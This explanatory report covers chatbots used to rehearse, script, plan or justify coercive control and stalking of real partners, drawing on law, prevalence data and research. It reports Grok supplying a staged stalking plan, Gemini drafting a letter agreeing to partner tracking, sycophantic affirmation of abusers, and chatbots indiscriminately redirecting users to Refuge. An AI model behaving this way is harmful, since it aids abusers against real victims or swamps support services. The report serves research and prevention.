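# Chatbots and the Rehearsal of Abuse, Stalking and Coercive Control

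## Coercive control, stalking and the kinds of chatbot involved

Some people use chatbots to practise, script, justify or plan the abuse of a real person. The target is usually a partner, a former partner or someone the user has fixated on. One user might act out a confrontation with a character who answers like his ex-wife. Another might ask for a message that will make a girlfriend feel guilty about seeing her friends. The abuse takes three overlapping forms: coercive control, stalking and technology-facilitated abuse. All three are older than today's chatbots, and the law and research on them explain much of why the chatbot cases are hard to judge.

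### Coercive control

Coercive control is a sustained pattern of surveillance, isolation, rules and threats by which one person takes away another's freedom of action. The idea owes much to Evan Stark, an American sociologist who helped found an early shelter for battered women. In *Coercive Control* (2007), Stark used court records and interviews to describe men's strategies, which included food logs and the policing of dress, speech, sex and work. He called coercive control a "liberty crime" because its main harm is the victim's loss of freedom, which a partner can cause without physical violence. The Australian Institute of Family Studies (AIFS) notes that there is no single agreed definition, and that coercive control also occurs between relatives and between carers and the people they look after.

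Section 76 of the *Serious Crime Act 2015* made coercive control a crime in England and Wales. A person commits the offence by repeatedly or continuously controlling or coercing someone with whom they have a personal connection. This includes current and former partners, relatives, and people who have had a child together. The behaviour must have a serious effect on the victim, and the offender must know, or ought to know, that it will. An effect is serious if the victim fears violence on at least two occasions, or suffers alarm or distress bad enough to disrupt daily life substantially. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

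Parliament passed the law in response to a failure of policing. In *Coercive Control*, a review article that shares the book's title, Stark and Hester (2019) describe research in Northumberland that followed domestic abuse calls through the justice system. More than 96% of the calls led to no conviction or punishment. Officers treated each complaint as new, so a man was no more likely to face a criminal sanction after his 50th offence than after his first. Some critics of the law feared from the start that police would neglect ordinary assaults while they looked for something as intangible as "control". Stark and Hester fault the English offence for requiring the victim to show fear or distress. Under Scotland's 2018 law, the test is instead whether the offender could reasonably have expected to cause harm.

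### Stalking, and why single acts look harmless

Stalking is a repeated course of unwanted pursuit, contact or monitoring that causes fear or distress. In England and Wales, the *Protection from Harassment Act 1997* lists examples such as following someone, contacting them by any means, loitering, watching them, and monitoring their use of email or the internet. People do several of these things lawfully every day. They amount to stalking only if they form part of a "course of conduct", which for a single victim means at least two occasions, and if the person knows or ought to know that the conduct amounts to harassment. New Zealand, which made stalking a stand-alone crime in May 2026, also requires two acts, within two years. Police there can serve a formal notice after one incident, and News Wire's *918 stalking notices and 140 charges under new NZ law* (2026) shows that they have issued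 far more notices than charges.

Repetition is needed because a single act can look harmless out of context. If a man sends flowers to the office of a woman who has left him, changed her number and told nobody where she now works, the flowers show that he has found her. A florist, receptionist or police officer who knows only about the delivery would think they were a gift. The Victims' Commissioner, who represents victims in England and Wales, has blamed poor responses to stalking partly on police "viewing incidents in isolation". An inspection of police work found that officers had recorded three in every 20 stalking cases as something else, according to the Ukrainian legal newspaper Закон і Бізнес's *Переслідування стане одним злочином замість двох* (2026), which summarises a BBC report.

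Abusers also separate individual acts from the pattern of abuse. Stark and Hester cite interviews with abusive men in counselling who disconnected their violent acts from one another in time and space, which let them regard each act as "not that bad" and blame the victim for the rest. A chatbot conversation can also leave out the pattern. One request for help wording a text message to a former partner reveals no more of it than one call to the police does, and the conversation contains only the user's account of the relationship.

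In the Home Office's *Biggest shake-up of stalking laws in over a decade* (2026), published on 26 November, the government announced a single stand-alone offence to replace the two stalking offences in English law. The more serious of the two requires that the victim fear violence or suffer serious alarm or distress. Reports differ on whether victims will still have to show fear. Hits Radio's *Stalking to be made an offence in biggest law shake-up since 2012* says they would not, which would protect people who do not know that someone is watching them. Закон і Бізнес reports that ministers promised only to consider dropping the requirement and have given no date for a bill.

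### Technology-facilitated abuse

Technology-facilitated abuse is abuse carried out through phones, accounts, trackers or other digital tools. It can be part of coercive control, stalking, or both. Chang, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026), in *Same violence, different answer*, observe that features built for convenience become tools for surveillance when the abuser is someone the victim is close to and trusts. Location tracking is one of the most common forms of this abuse. It can pass for affection, because a partner who says that someone in love has nothing to hide is asking for something that many couples share willingly.

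Few stalking victims experience only online abuse. The Suzy Lamplugh Trust, a British charity that supports stalking victims, has reported that every case reaching its helpline now combines online and offline conduct. *Invisible No More* (McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues, 2026), a study of chatbots and violence against women, cites this figure. The figure covers only people who sought help, who may differ from those who did not.

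### How common the abuse is, and who suffers it

The World Health Organization's *Violence against women* (2026) gives the widest figures. It estimates that, as of 2023, 840 million women and girls, nearly one in three, had suffered physical or sexual violence from a partner or sexual violence from someone else. Among women aged 15 and over who had ever had a partner, 24.7% had experienced physical or sexual violence from one. In the preceding 12 months, 316 million were abused by a partner, according to *lifetime toll 840 million women faced partner or sexual violence*, a notice of the WHO findings on the South African Medical Research Council's website. The WHO includes controlling behaviour in its definition of partner violence, but these figures count only physical and sexual violence, so they exclude women whose partners control them without assaulting them.

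England and Wales have a broader measure, a household crime survey by the Office for National Statistics (ONS) in which people answer the questions about abuse privately. The ONS's *Domestic abuse in England and Wales overview* (2026) estimates that 4.7 million people aged 16 and over, or 9.6%, experienced domestic abuse in the year to March 2026, up from 7.8% a year earlier. Abuse by former partners accounts for the rise. The ONS believes that some of the increase is real, but changes to the questionnaire may have inflated it. The ONS's October 2026 crime bulletin estimates that 1.9 million people, or 3.9%, experienced stalking over the same year.

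| Share of people aged 16 and over, England and Wales | Women | Men | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic abuse, year to March 2026 | 11.5% | 7.6% | ONS, November 2026 |
| Domestic abuse, sexual victimisation or stalking, year to March 2026 | 12.8% | 8.9% | ONS, October 2026 |
| Stalking, year to March 2024 | 4.0% | 2.3% | ONS, September 2024 |
| Stalking at any time since age 16 | 20.2% | 8.7% | ONS, September 2024 |

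Women are victims more often than men, though men are a large minority. The gap is wider in police records, where 71.6% of the victims of domestic abuse crimes are female. Repeat abuse may explain part of the difference between the survey and police figures, since a survey of this kind counts a person once however often the abuse recurs. In the Northumberland research, many of the male offenders were repeat offenders and the female offenders were not. Researchers generally regard coercive control as something that men mostly do to women, although women also abuse partners and coercive control also occurs in same-sex couples.

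There is no national count of coercive control. When the ONS redesigned its questions in 2025 to fit the new laws more closely, it said it still could not separately estimate the number of victims of the section 76 offence.

### Three kinds of chatbot

McGlynn and colleagues define an AI chatbot as a system, built on a large general model, that mainly converses in natural language and can simulate human interaction in roles a person might otherwise fill. Chatbot products differ in which of these roles they encourage.

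General-purpose assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, answer questions, write documents and give advice. McGlynn and colleagues report that ChatGPT alone had close to a billion weekly users by March 2026. An abuser can use these assistants to draft a letter or air a grievance, without having to look for a special tool.

Companion chatbots such as Replika offer a continuing relationship with one artificial friend or lover, and the product depends on the user coming back. About one in three British adults have reportedly used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year, though that figure includes people who confide in an ordinary assistant.

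On character platforms such as Character.AI and Chub AI, users write and share personas, which are characters for the chatbot to play. They may invent a persona or copy it from a real person. Users then roleplay, acting out scenes with the character. McGlynn and colleagues found that Chub AI suggested "domestic abuse" as one of its standard categories. These kinds of product overlap, because a general-purpose assistant will also play a character if asked.

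### Memory, instructions, refusals and sycophancy

Within a conversation, a chatbot's replies draw on what the user has already typed. Many products also have a memory feature that carries details from one conversation to the next. A man who has complained about his wife for a month doesn't have to explain again who she is.

System instructions are text, written by the company or the persona's author, that comes before the conversation and sets the chatbot's role, tone and limits. They can loosen limits as well as impose them. In its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI tells them to avoid gratuitous abuse or harassment of individuals "unless explicitly instructed to do so". McGlynn and colleagues ask whether a roleplay could supply that instruction.

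A chatbot refuses when it declines some or all of a request. Companies train their models to refuse certain harmful requests, with uneven results. Chang and colleagues gave seven widely used models the same scripted situation in nine languages. A woman has told her boyfriend that he may not track her location. She then asks for help with a letter that apologises, takes all the blame and promises to comply. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 never wrote the letter. The other five models refused more than three times as often in English as in Chinese. In one English reply, Gemini 3.5 Flash described the boyfriend's argument as manipulation but still drafted a letter in which she agreed to turn the tracking on. The test used invented messages, so it does not measure how often real users get such letters. The user was also the victim, and an abuser would be unlikely to describe the situation so candidly.

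Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or of other people. Companies tune their models partly on signals of human approval, and McGlynn and colleagues argue that this inclines the models to affirm what users say and continue whatever story they begin. Chang and colleagues review experiments in which models also affirmed users' accounts of personal quarrels. An abuser's target is not there to give a different account. A sycophantic model would tend to agree with the men in counselling who saw their violence as a string of minor, unconnected incidents.

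An abuser could always ask a friend or search the web, but a friend may object or warn the target, and a web page gives everyone the same advice. A chatbot answers at once and in private, and an abuser can practise on it, consult it or be encouraged by it. McGlynn and colleagues argue that chatbots help people move faster from curiosity to abuse because their help is personal, specific and encouraging. They base this judgement on published material, a workshop and 15 interviews with specialists, and they did not follow users over time to see what they did.

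## What rehearsal is, and how it differs from fantasy, scripting and planning

A conversation with a chatbot about hurting or controlling a former partner may be a fantasy, a rehearsal, a request for words to send, a plan, or a search for agreement. One chat can contain all five. They differ in what the user wants and what he gains from the conversation.

To illustrate the differences, suppose Ruth has left Colin after six years and is staying with her sister. Colin opens a chatbot at midnight.

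### Five uses of the same chatbot

Fantasy is imagining or acting out abuse with no step towards doing it. For example, Colin writes a scene in which he shouts at Ruth until she begs to come home, and the chatbot plays her. The scene can be vicious and use her real name and still be fantasy, as long as the scene is all he wants, and Ruth's situation does not change if he stops there.

Rehearsal is using a chatbot to practise conduct that the user intends, or is coming to intend, to carry out on a target. The target is the real, identifiable person at whom the abuse is or would be directed. Two nights later, Colin sets the scene at the sister's front door and tries out a threat that he will stop paying for Ruth's car unless she comes back. The character gives in at once. Colin types that Ruth would never do that, she would shut the door, and he reruns the scene until he has worked out what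 to say once she has shut it. He now wants to get better at frightening her. The definition includes "is coming to intend" because people do not always decide to act before they start practising. Colin may start the evening with no thought of going to the house and have picked a day by the fourth run, and what he types may not show when the fantasy became a rehearsal.

Scripting is having a chatbot write words or documents to be used on or against a target. For example, Colin asks for a message that will make Ruth feel guilty, or for a letter to her employer hinting that she is unstable. He doesn't have to practise anything, and what the chatbot writes reaches Ruth or someone who matters to her. Much scripting of personal messages is harmless. Associated Press' *‘I had AI write my breakup text’* (2026) covers birthday tributes and wedding vows as well as a break-up text. For the harmful kind,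 a page by CARE (2026), a British Christian charity, quotes Emma Pickering of the domestic abuse charity Refuge, who says abusers can use AI to write menacing messages hinting that they are watching the victim and know who she talks to. Pickering is speaking as a practitioner and gives no count of cases.

Planning is using a chatbot to work out the means, time, place or sequence of abusive acts. Colin asks for help choosing an evening when Ruth will be alone. He has moved from working out what he will say to working out when and where he will say it. McGlynn and colleagues describe a test in which investigators asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, about stalking a former partner. Grok gave them a staged plan that ran from the days after the break-up to physical violence. The test shows that one product would supply such a plan, but not how many abusers ask for one.

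Validation is a chatbot's agreement with the user's account of a target or with the user's intended conduct, and some users seek it. Colin describes the break-up, leaves out the reasons Ruth gave, and asks whether she owes him an explanation face to face. A "yes" may leave him surer that he is in the right, though it gives him no new information and no message to send. He might want that reassurance before he does anything else, or between rehearsals of the scene at the door.

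These five activities are not stages that everyone passes through. A man can send a scripted threat without rehearsing anything, and many people who fantasise or ask for sympathy presumably go no further. Someone can also do two of them at the same time. If Colin pastes in a draft message and asks the chatbot to reply as Ruth would, he is both scripting and rehearsing.

### The marks of rehearsal

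Rehearsal depends on intention, which anyone reading the chat has to infer. Four marks suggest it:

- The target is identifiable.
- The user plays himself.
- The user corrects the chatbot's performance against how the target really behaves.
- The user intends to use the result outside the chat.

The marks follow from the definition. Nobody appears to have tested them on real conversations, and each can mislead in both directions.

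Colin's fantasy on the first night had an identifiable target because he used Ruth's name. If on another night he called her Kate, moved her to a different town and practised the same threat, a reader would see only a quarrel with an invented woman. A man who practises intimidation for use on whichever woman he dates next has no target yet, so under this definition he is not rehearsing. McGlynn and colleagues use the word more broadly, and write that scenes with invented characters can "rehearse abuse against women and girls". The narrower sense is better suited to asking whether a particular person is in danger, but it excludes the man who has no target yet.

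Playing oneself is a weak sign of rehearsal, because character platforms encourage it. Lee and Joseph (2026), in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, studied 2.1 million greetings, the messages that open a chat, set the scene and typically address the user as "you". Fights with boyfriends were among the most popular themes, and some of the boyfriends were abusive. Two annotators who did not know the purpose of the task each compared the user with the other characters in 300 greetings. They rated the user less powerful in 42.8% of their answers and more powerful in 16.8%. The user therefore starts in Ruth's position more often than in Colin's, though greetings cannot show what users went on to do. Colin could also rehearse by playing Ruth and having the chatbot play him, to find out which threat is hardest to answer.

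The most telling visible sign of rehearsal is probably that the user corrects how the chatbot plays the other person. Someone preparing to meet Ruth has a reason to make the simulated Ruth harder to frighten, while someone who only wants a satisfying scene has little reason to do so. A reporter for 404 Media tried a "closure" chatbot that plays people who have stopped replying, and the chatbot playing a former date said it had thought about the reporter a lot. The reporter doubted that this would help anyone get over a rejection. It would also be useless for rehearsal, since a real former date is unlikely to talk that way.

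But people also correct characters for innocent reasons, as a widow might tell a chatbot that her husband never used a certain word. People can also rehearse without correcting the chatbot. If Colin has given it Ruth's old messages, or it remembers the earlier nights, it may play her well the first time. He may also be satisfied with a poor imitation. A sycophantic chatbot could play a Ruth who gives way, and he could go to her door expecting her to do the same.

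Unlike the other marks, intended use is part of the definition of rehearsal, so some intention must be present, even if it is still forming. The chat can easily show no sign of it, because Colin does not need to tell the chatbot what he will do on Thursday. A stated use does not prove rehearsal either. For example, Colin means to post the letter to Ruth's employer, but he has not practised anything.

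All four marks can be present when nobody is preparing to abuse anyone. An employee who practises asking for a pay rise has a real manager in mind, plays himself, corrects the chatbot's replies as the manager and means to use the result in the real conversation. At most, the marks show that someone is practising for an encounter with a real person, and whether the conduct is abusive has to be judged separately.

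### Harmless and useful lookalikes

Suppose Ruth opens a chatbot on the same night. She has to collect her things from Colin's house and doesn't want to agree to come back, so she asks the chatbot to play him. It makes him shout, so she explains that he would go quiet and ask who she has been talking to. She repeats the scene until she can say no when he does that. Her chat has every mark that Colin's has. The content may not distinguish the two chats either. Ruth might practise a warning that she will call the police, and Colin might describe himself as the injured party. He could do so sincerely, like the abusive men in Stark and Hester's review who blamed their victims.

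Therapists have long used exercises of this kind. A client may speak, even furiously, to an empty chair as though a parent or former partner were sitting in it. Some researchers are now designing chatbots for similar work. *Cloning the Self for Mental Well-Being* (2026) discusses chatbots that copy their user, and cites early studies in which people used such agents to revisit past identities or "rehearse future selves".

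Programmes for men who have abused their partners also use roleplay. A man may replay an argument from home to find when he could have walked away, then practise doing so. A transcript of the replayed argument could look like Colin's scene at the door. In the programme, however, a facilitator knows the man's history and can stop the scene, and staff may be in touch with his partner. A man who copies the exercise alone with a chatbot has none of these protections, even if he wants to change.

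A person may also act out abuse that they have suffered, perhaps to give it a different ending. The abuser in the scene is based on a real person, and the user may correct his lines until they sound right, or even speak them. This differs from rehearsal only in that the user doesn't intend to use it outside the chat, and intent is the feature of rehearsal that a transcript shows least reliably. Some users who choose abusive-boyfriend characters on Character.AI may be doing this, though Lee and Joseph's data cannot show why anyone chose one.

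The overlap extends to planning. A victim drawing up a safety plan needs to know what a stalker is likely to do next, and a stalker might want the same information. McGlynn and colleagues suggest that chatbots could direct such users to support services. Pickering told them that chatbots have begun to do this indiscriminately, and that Refuge's helpline now receives many more calls as a result, many from people it is not set up to help.

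### Four roles for the chatbot

The five uses above describe what the user is doing. In their March 2026 report, McGlynn and colleagues instead classify cases by what the chatbot does, and they identify four roles for chatbots in violence against women and girls. The last column of the table applies these roles to Colin.

| Role | What the chatbot does | An example from McGlynn and colleagues | Colin's uses |
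|---|---|---|---|
| Driven | Starts or commits abuse without particular prompting | A companion chatbot sends its user unwanted sexual messages | None |
| Enabled | Gives advice, tools or encouragement for abuse that the user commits | Personalised guidance on stalking | Rehearsal, scripting, planning |
| Simulated | Acts out abuse together with the user | Scenes of rape or incest | Fantasy, rehearsal |
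| Normalising | Condones, excuses or trivialises abuse | Replika agrees with an insult to women in general | Validation-seeking |

The paper uses "enabled" rather than "facilitated" because "facilitated" mostly describes the misuse of neutral technology, such as smart home devices. The paper does not treat a chatbot's personal, encouraging help as neutral. Normalising is one of the four roles and also an effect of the other three. The Replika example is old, since every Replika study the paper reviewed used data from 2023 or earlier.

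When Colin practises his threat, the chatbot simulates abuse by playing Ruth, and it enables abuse by helping him prepare for the real one. The scheme's roles overlap by design. McGlynn and colleagues give the example of a companion that messages its user to suggest a roleplay, which could count as both driven and simulated. But their detailed cases keep "enabled" and "simulated" apart. The "enabled" cases are stalking, harassment and grooming, where the victims are real and the chatbot mostly gives advice. The "simulated" cases are sexual scenes, mainly with invented characters. A man who practises coercion on a copy of his former partner doesn't closely resemble either group and is easy to overlook.

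McGlynn and colleagues reject the word "roleplay" for simulated abuse because "play" suggests fun, leisure and harmlessness, which they think minimises what happens in scenes of rape and child sexual abuse. Their complaint is fair for those scenes, but "roleplay" is also the ordinary name for what Ruth does before she collects her things, and for what the men in a perpetrator programme do. Saying that the same format can serve an abuser or a victim requires a neutral word for it.

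A more serious objection is that the "simulated" class groups invented people with real ones. McGlynn and colleagues describe its characters as fictional but add that they may replicate known individuals, so a scene with an invented woman and a scene with Ruth fall into the same class. They mention reports that several people harassing an American politician used Grok to produce rape fantasies. They discuss this case, in which there was a real person to protect, alongside a journalist's test of an invented character on a companion app.

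The grouping does suit their main purpose of holding companies responsible for how they design chatbots. A character that continues a scene after someone in it refuses or shows distress has the same design fault, whoever the character is. Who the victim is also matters less if the worry is that such scenes make violence against women seem acceptable, but it matters more than almost anything else about the chat when judging whether a particular woman is at risk. No classification can settle whether rehearsal makes the abuse more likely.

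The same mixing affects the evidence on scale. To show that simulated abuse is not a niche problem, McGlynn and colleagues cite an analysis of a million ChatGPT interaction logs in which sexual roleplay made up over 12% of queries. That figure includes scenes that involve no abuse and no real person, so it does not measure how common abusive roleplay is. It is even less useful for estimating how common rehearsal is, since rehearsal need not be sexual.

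### Personas copied from real people

A persona copied from a real person is the hardest case to judge, because the copying provides an identifiable person and much of the correction before the user starts the scene. Such a persona is also easy to make. According to a guide on Hwb, the Welsh Government's education website, anyone can create a Character.AI character and choose information for it always to remember.

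In 2026 journalists reported that young people in China were making chatbots of their former partners. In *China trend of AI replicas of exes sparks debates about emotional cheating*, Zhang (2026) describes users who upload chat logs, photos and social media posts to create a basic version of the person, then refine it with memories of trips, eating habits, anniversaries and past arguments. SourcePulse's listing for one version of the software, *ex-skill*, describes a store of shared memories and a persona with layers for speaking style, emotional patterns and behaviour in the relationship. About a month after its creation, the software had 5,317 stars, which are bookmarks on the code-sharing site GitHub. Stars are a better measure of curiosity than of use, and none of these reports includes information on how many people have built a chatbot of a former partner or what they did with it.

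The makers say the software is for healing, "not for harassment, stalking, or privacy invasion", according to Oddity Central's *People Are Creating Digital Versions of Their Ex-Partners*. Many users probably do want it for healing. But it would work equally well for Colin. If he gave it six years of messages, he would have a copy of Ruth that argued the way she does, and he could practise on it as often as he liked. The past arguments that make the copy comforting to someone who misses a partner would also make it useful to someone planning the next argument. For either purpose, he would have used Ruth's private messages without asking her.

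Some evidence suggests that chatbot copies of real people comfort their users. *Talking to an AI Mirror* (2025) cites research in which Replika users modelled their companions on people they knew, and many reported emotional support. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (2025) recounts how Joshua Barbeau used a chatbot to talk to a simulation of his fiancée eight years after her death. These are users' own reports and don't include the views of the people they copied.

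The best-known copy made without consent is of Jennifer Ann Crecente, a high school student in Austin, Texas, whose former boyfriend murdered her in 2006. Her father, Drew Crecente, founded a charity in her name to raise awareness of violence in teenage relationships. Loh's *A girl murdered in 2006 was just revived as an AI chatbot* reports that in October 2024 he learned from a Google alert that there was a persona of her on Character.AI. It had her name and yearbook photo, and users had already started at least 69 chats with it. He asked the company to delete it, keep the data on who had made it and prevent any more, and received an automated reply. Her uncle, a journalist with a large following, complained publicly, and within about 90 minutes the company announced that it had removed the persona for breaking its rules on impersonation.

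What is known about the persona does not support treating the case as a continuation of partner abuse, although it looks like one because of how she died. The profile quoted by the Daily Dot presented her as a friendly expert on video games, technology and journalism, subjects that seem to come from her uncle's career. It did not mention a relationship or violence. The maker's motive and the content of the chats are unknown. The persona had only the first of the four marks, a real and identifiable person. It still hurt her family badly, and her father described having to confront the trauma again.

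Other personas were more plainly hostile. *A mother suing Google and a chatbot site over her son's suicide* (Nolan, 2025) reports that in March 2025 the mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had killed himself after months of intense use of Character.AI, found chatbots imitating him on the platform. Futurism's *Insult to Injury* reports that a different user had made each one and that some mocked him openly. Newser's *Dad Discovers Murdered Daughter Is Now a Chatbot* (2024) relays Wired's finding that users had made personas of people without their consent, including women who already faced harassment online. Of the reported cases, theirs are the closest to Ruth's, because these women are living targets of existing abuse. Even so, a persona can be used without any rehearsal, to humiliate its subject in public or to deceive strangers, as when a Massachusetts stalker made chatbots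 that impersonated his victim.

Rules against impersonation do not fit rehearsal well. Vincent Conitzer, an AI ethicist at Oxford, told Loh that the Crecente persona was "not quite impersonation", since it was openly an AI. Colin would not be deceiving anyone either, because he knows the character is not Ruth and she has no way of finding out that it exists. Drew Crecente learned of his daughter's persona only because it was public and Google had indexed it.

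Research on public characters has the same limitation. Lee and Joseph counted 2.2 billion interactions with Character.AI personas of real people, but these were celebrities, athletes and K-pop singers. They started with names that appeared in more than 25 greetings and excluded ambiguous ones. They would not have counted a persona of one man's former partner, even if he had made it public.

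## How abusers learn to use technology against partners

Abusers were using technology against their partners long before they could ask a chatbot for help, and domestic violence researchers had already studied how. These findings are the baseline for judging what chatbots add. The evidence comes from victims and the professionals who help them, forum posts by people who were monitoring their partners, and the accounts abusers in perpetrator programmes gave of themselves. None of these sources provides a representative sample of abusers.

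### Access matters more than skill

Freed, Palmer and colleagues (2018) give the fullest account from the victims' side in *A Stalker's Paradise*. They worked with New York City's office on domestic violence and recruited through its five Family Justice Centers, where victims can get legal, housing and other help. They held 11 focus groups with 39 survivors and interviewed 50 professionals, mostly case managers, social workers and lawyers, but also seven police officers. All the survivors were women, and all but one said they no longer lived with the abuser.

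Most of the abuse they described took little technical skill. The researchers call the typical abuser a "UI-bound adversary", someone who gets into a device or account through its ordinary screens and menus, as its owner would. Security engineers usually design against a stranger who has to break in, but an abusive partner may have paid for the phone and may sleep in the same room as it.

Twenty participants described abusers who had bought the victim's device, and 27 described abusers who controlled the victim's accounts, often because the couple shared a phone plan. Twenty-eight said that victims had given their partners passwords while the relationship was still good, to show that they could be trusted. Other victims gave them up under threat. Abusers also knew enough about their partners' lives to guess their way into accounts. Participants knew of only three cases in which someone had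 confirmed spyware on a device. Another 15 suspected it because the abuser seemed to know the contents of private calls and messages, but a shared account could also explain that. No participant had used software that might have shown whether spyware was present.

These are counts of the people who mentioned each kind of abuse, and a professional might have been describing many clients, so the numbers do not show how common each kind is. The study also has little information about male victims or same-sex couples.

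Freed and colleagues found that harassment by phone and social media often began or got worse when the couple separated and the abuser could no longer reach the victim in person. Even after losing access to her phone, an abuser could still use what he knew about her. He knew when a call would disturb her most, and some abusers posted threats that only the victim would recognise.

A man who lives with his partner and holds her phone account therefore needs little technical instruction from a chatbot. Colin, by contrast, has lost some of his access because Ruth has moved out and may have changed her passwords, but he still has six years of knowledge about her. A chatbot could help him turn that knowledge into messages or a plan.

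### What abusers admit

Abusers' own accounts also suggest that most of this abuse is technically simple. *Abusive Partner Perspectives on Technology Abuse* (Bellini, 2024) pooled seven studies carried out in perpetrator programmes between 2018 and 2021, with 152 abusive partners in total. All of them talked about using technology to abuse a current or former partner. Hurtful or threatening messages came up most often (56), followed by breaking the partner's devices (43) and monitoring (27). Sharing intimate images, exposing private information and impersonation came up only five times in total.

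Messages were the most common form of abuse in these accounts, and language models are good at writing them. But people don't need a chatbot to write an explicit threat, such as one participant's text threatening to murder a former partner and dispose of the body. A chatbot would be more useful for the kind of message that Refuge's Emma Pickering described, which hints at surveillance without stating a threat.

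The participants' accounts are unreliable because some exaggerated what they could do and others understated what they had done. One boasted of being able to control "the direction of the Wi-Fi waves" to switch a partner's devices on and off. Another claimed to have destroyed a partner's laptop once, then admitted in a later session to destroying several. Participants spoke far more often about being victims of technology abuse than about deliberately committing it. They always showed embarrassment or shame when they admitted to the rarer forms, so those forms may be undercounted.

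Surveys of the public produce much higher figures. Input's *Americans are obsessed with digitally stalking their loved ones* reports a Norton survey in which nearly half of Americans admitted to cyberstalking a current or former partner. One in three had read through a partner's phone, and one in ten had downloaded an app made for monitoring partners. Men were 2.5 times as likely as women to monitor a partner. Norton sells security software, so it had a commercial interest in a high number, and its total counts both people who looked through a partner's phone and people who installed surveillance software.

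Surveys of victims give much lower figures. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026) cites European data showing that 5% of women had experienced cyberstalking since the age of 15, and 11% cyber-harassment. The surveys covered different countries and different groups, victims in one case and perpetrators in the other, but much of the gap between 5% and nearly half must come from how stalking was defined in each.

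Self-report is also unreliable because people do not report as abuse what they consider normal. When a facilitator in one of Bellini's studies asked a participant about intimidating texts to a current partner, he replied, "who hasn't sent nasty texts to a partner before?" He would probably disclose this in a survey only if the question were about the texts rather than about abuse. In the Norton survey, 38% of those who admitted monitoring a partner said they were "just curious", and 44% said they did not trust the partner.

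Support workers can report what they see without relying on abusers to be honest. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026) cites studies which found that more than 85% of domestic violence practitioners in the United States have worked with clients who suffered technology-facilitated abuse. This suggests that the problem is routine in their work, though the figure could be high even if only a minority of each practitioner's clients were affected.

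### Instruction, justification and company

People who wanted to monitor a partner but did not know how could ask others online. In *The Tools and Tactics Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance*, Tseng, Bellini and colleagues (2020) studied five forums with a total of more than 200,000 posts. Three of the forums were for people investigating a partner's suspected infidelity. Of the 750 threads the researchers sampled, 370 were about monitoring a partner.

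Some users of the forums wrote general how-to guides, and others gave individuals one-to-one help with their own problems. About a third of the threads on surveillance escalated towards more intrusive monitoring, and someone dissuaded the user in only a handful.

Forum users also supplied justifications for monitoring their partners. Bellini and colleagues (2021), in *So-called privacy breeds evil*, analysed 556 of these users' stories about such monitoring. Persuasive Lab's *Interdependent Privacy and Surveillance in Intimate Relationships* (2020), a summary by a researcher at the University of Lausanne, lists the reasons they gave: to make sure that a partner was faithful, to gather evidence of a betrayal, to explain a sudden change in behaviour, or to control the partner's devices and accounts. The first three reasons present the user as an investigator with a duty to find the truth. Only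 the last sounds like control in the users' own terms, though all four led to monitoring.

The forums also gave users company. Users boasted about what they had done, comforted others with similar experiences and told newcomers to share their own stories before asking for answers. Rosanna Bellini, who worked on both forum studies, told Input that many perpetrators would not want to tell people they know about such behaviour. On a forum they found a network of people willing to help, which made wanting to control a partner seem common. On one popular forum, a new post appeared every 15 minutes.

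Bellini and colleagues arrange the stories in four stages. A user first has expectations of how a partner should behave, which can include open access to the partner's information. Something then makes the user suspicious, and their attitude changes. Surveillance follows. It may escalate, or it may lessen if the user feels reassured or doesn't know how to go further. The last stage is reflection, which Persuasive Lab says only users who stopped monitoring might reach. Some of them concluded that they had violated their own values and deleted what they had collected.

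The stages suggest that an objection might work at certain moments. One forum user wrote that he had gone through his girlfriend's phone every night while she slept, had made himself stop, and knew his thoughts were "crazy". He sounds as if he could have been open to persuasion. But Bellini told Input that users went from suspicion to planning very quickly, and they met little resistance on the forums.

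Readers of a forum post cannot tell whether the writer did what he described. Tseng and colleagues refer to "(potential) attackers" because a person who asks how to monitor a partner may never do it. Forum posts also leave out abusers who never post. They may well be the majority, since most of the abuse in New York required little instruction.

### Forum, search engine and chatbot

No published study appears to have compared how a forum, a search engine and a chatbot respond to the same request. The table is a judgement based on separate studies and on how the products work.

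| | Forum | Search engine | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Depends on when someone replies | Seconds, but the user has to read and choose | Seconds, including answers to follow-up questions |
| Tailoring to a named person | Other users respond to the story but do not know the target | The user can look the target up but has to piece the results together | Uses whatever the user supplies, and some products can also search for the target |
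| Privacy | Strangers read the post, often without knowing who wrote it | Other users do not see the search | Other users do not see the conversation |
| Chance of an objection | Low on the forums studied | Very low | High with some products and close to nil with others |

A man who turns to a forum has to find it, write out his story for strangers and wait for a reply, which gives him time to reconsider. Bellini told Input that easy access to surveillance tools was pushing people who might otherwise have thought twice into monitoring their partners. If that is right, a chatbot that answers in seconds could have the same effect, though Bellini was talking about search engines and shops.

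Before chatbots, forum users were already giving each other personal advice one-to-one. Chatbots can go further when they can search for the target. In one test that McGlynn and colleagues describe, Grok made its stalking plan more specific once investigators had named a classmate's university. A forum member could have done the same research, but few would take the time to do it for a stranger.

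The clearest evidence on privacy comes from research on victims. In *Ethical Implications of AI‐Driven Chatbots in Domestic Violence Support*, Mielismäki and Husso (2025) interviewed 25 victims, support professionals and criminal justice experts in Finland. They discuss how chatbots can give instant answers and how anonymity can spare victims the fear of being judged. An abuser who would be ashamed to ask a friend could also value that speed and anonymity. The company running the chatbot can read the conversation but may not do so. One technology company employee told McGlynn and colleagues that the employer scanned for child sexual abuse material but otherwise treated what users typed as private and did not search it for violations.

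Because the forums were public, researchers could read the posts. If people who would once have posted on an infidelity forum now ask a chatbot instead, the best source of evidence on how abusers learn will shrink.

The alternatives differ most in whether anyone objects. In perpetrator programmes, objecting is part of the facilitator's job. In an example Bellini assembled from several participants' words, a man explains that he set up a home security system to alert him whenever his partner went out. The facilitator stops him, partly so that the others do not learn how he did it, and asks the group why he needs to know where she is. Another participant then asks why he has to text her all the time.

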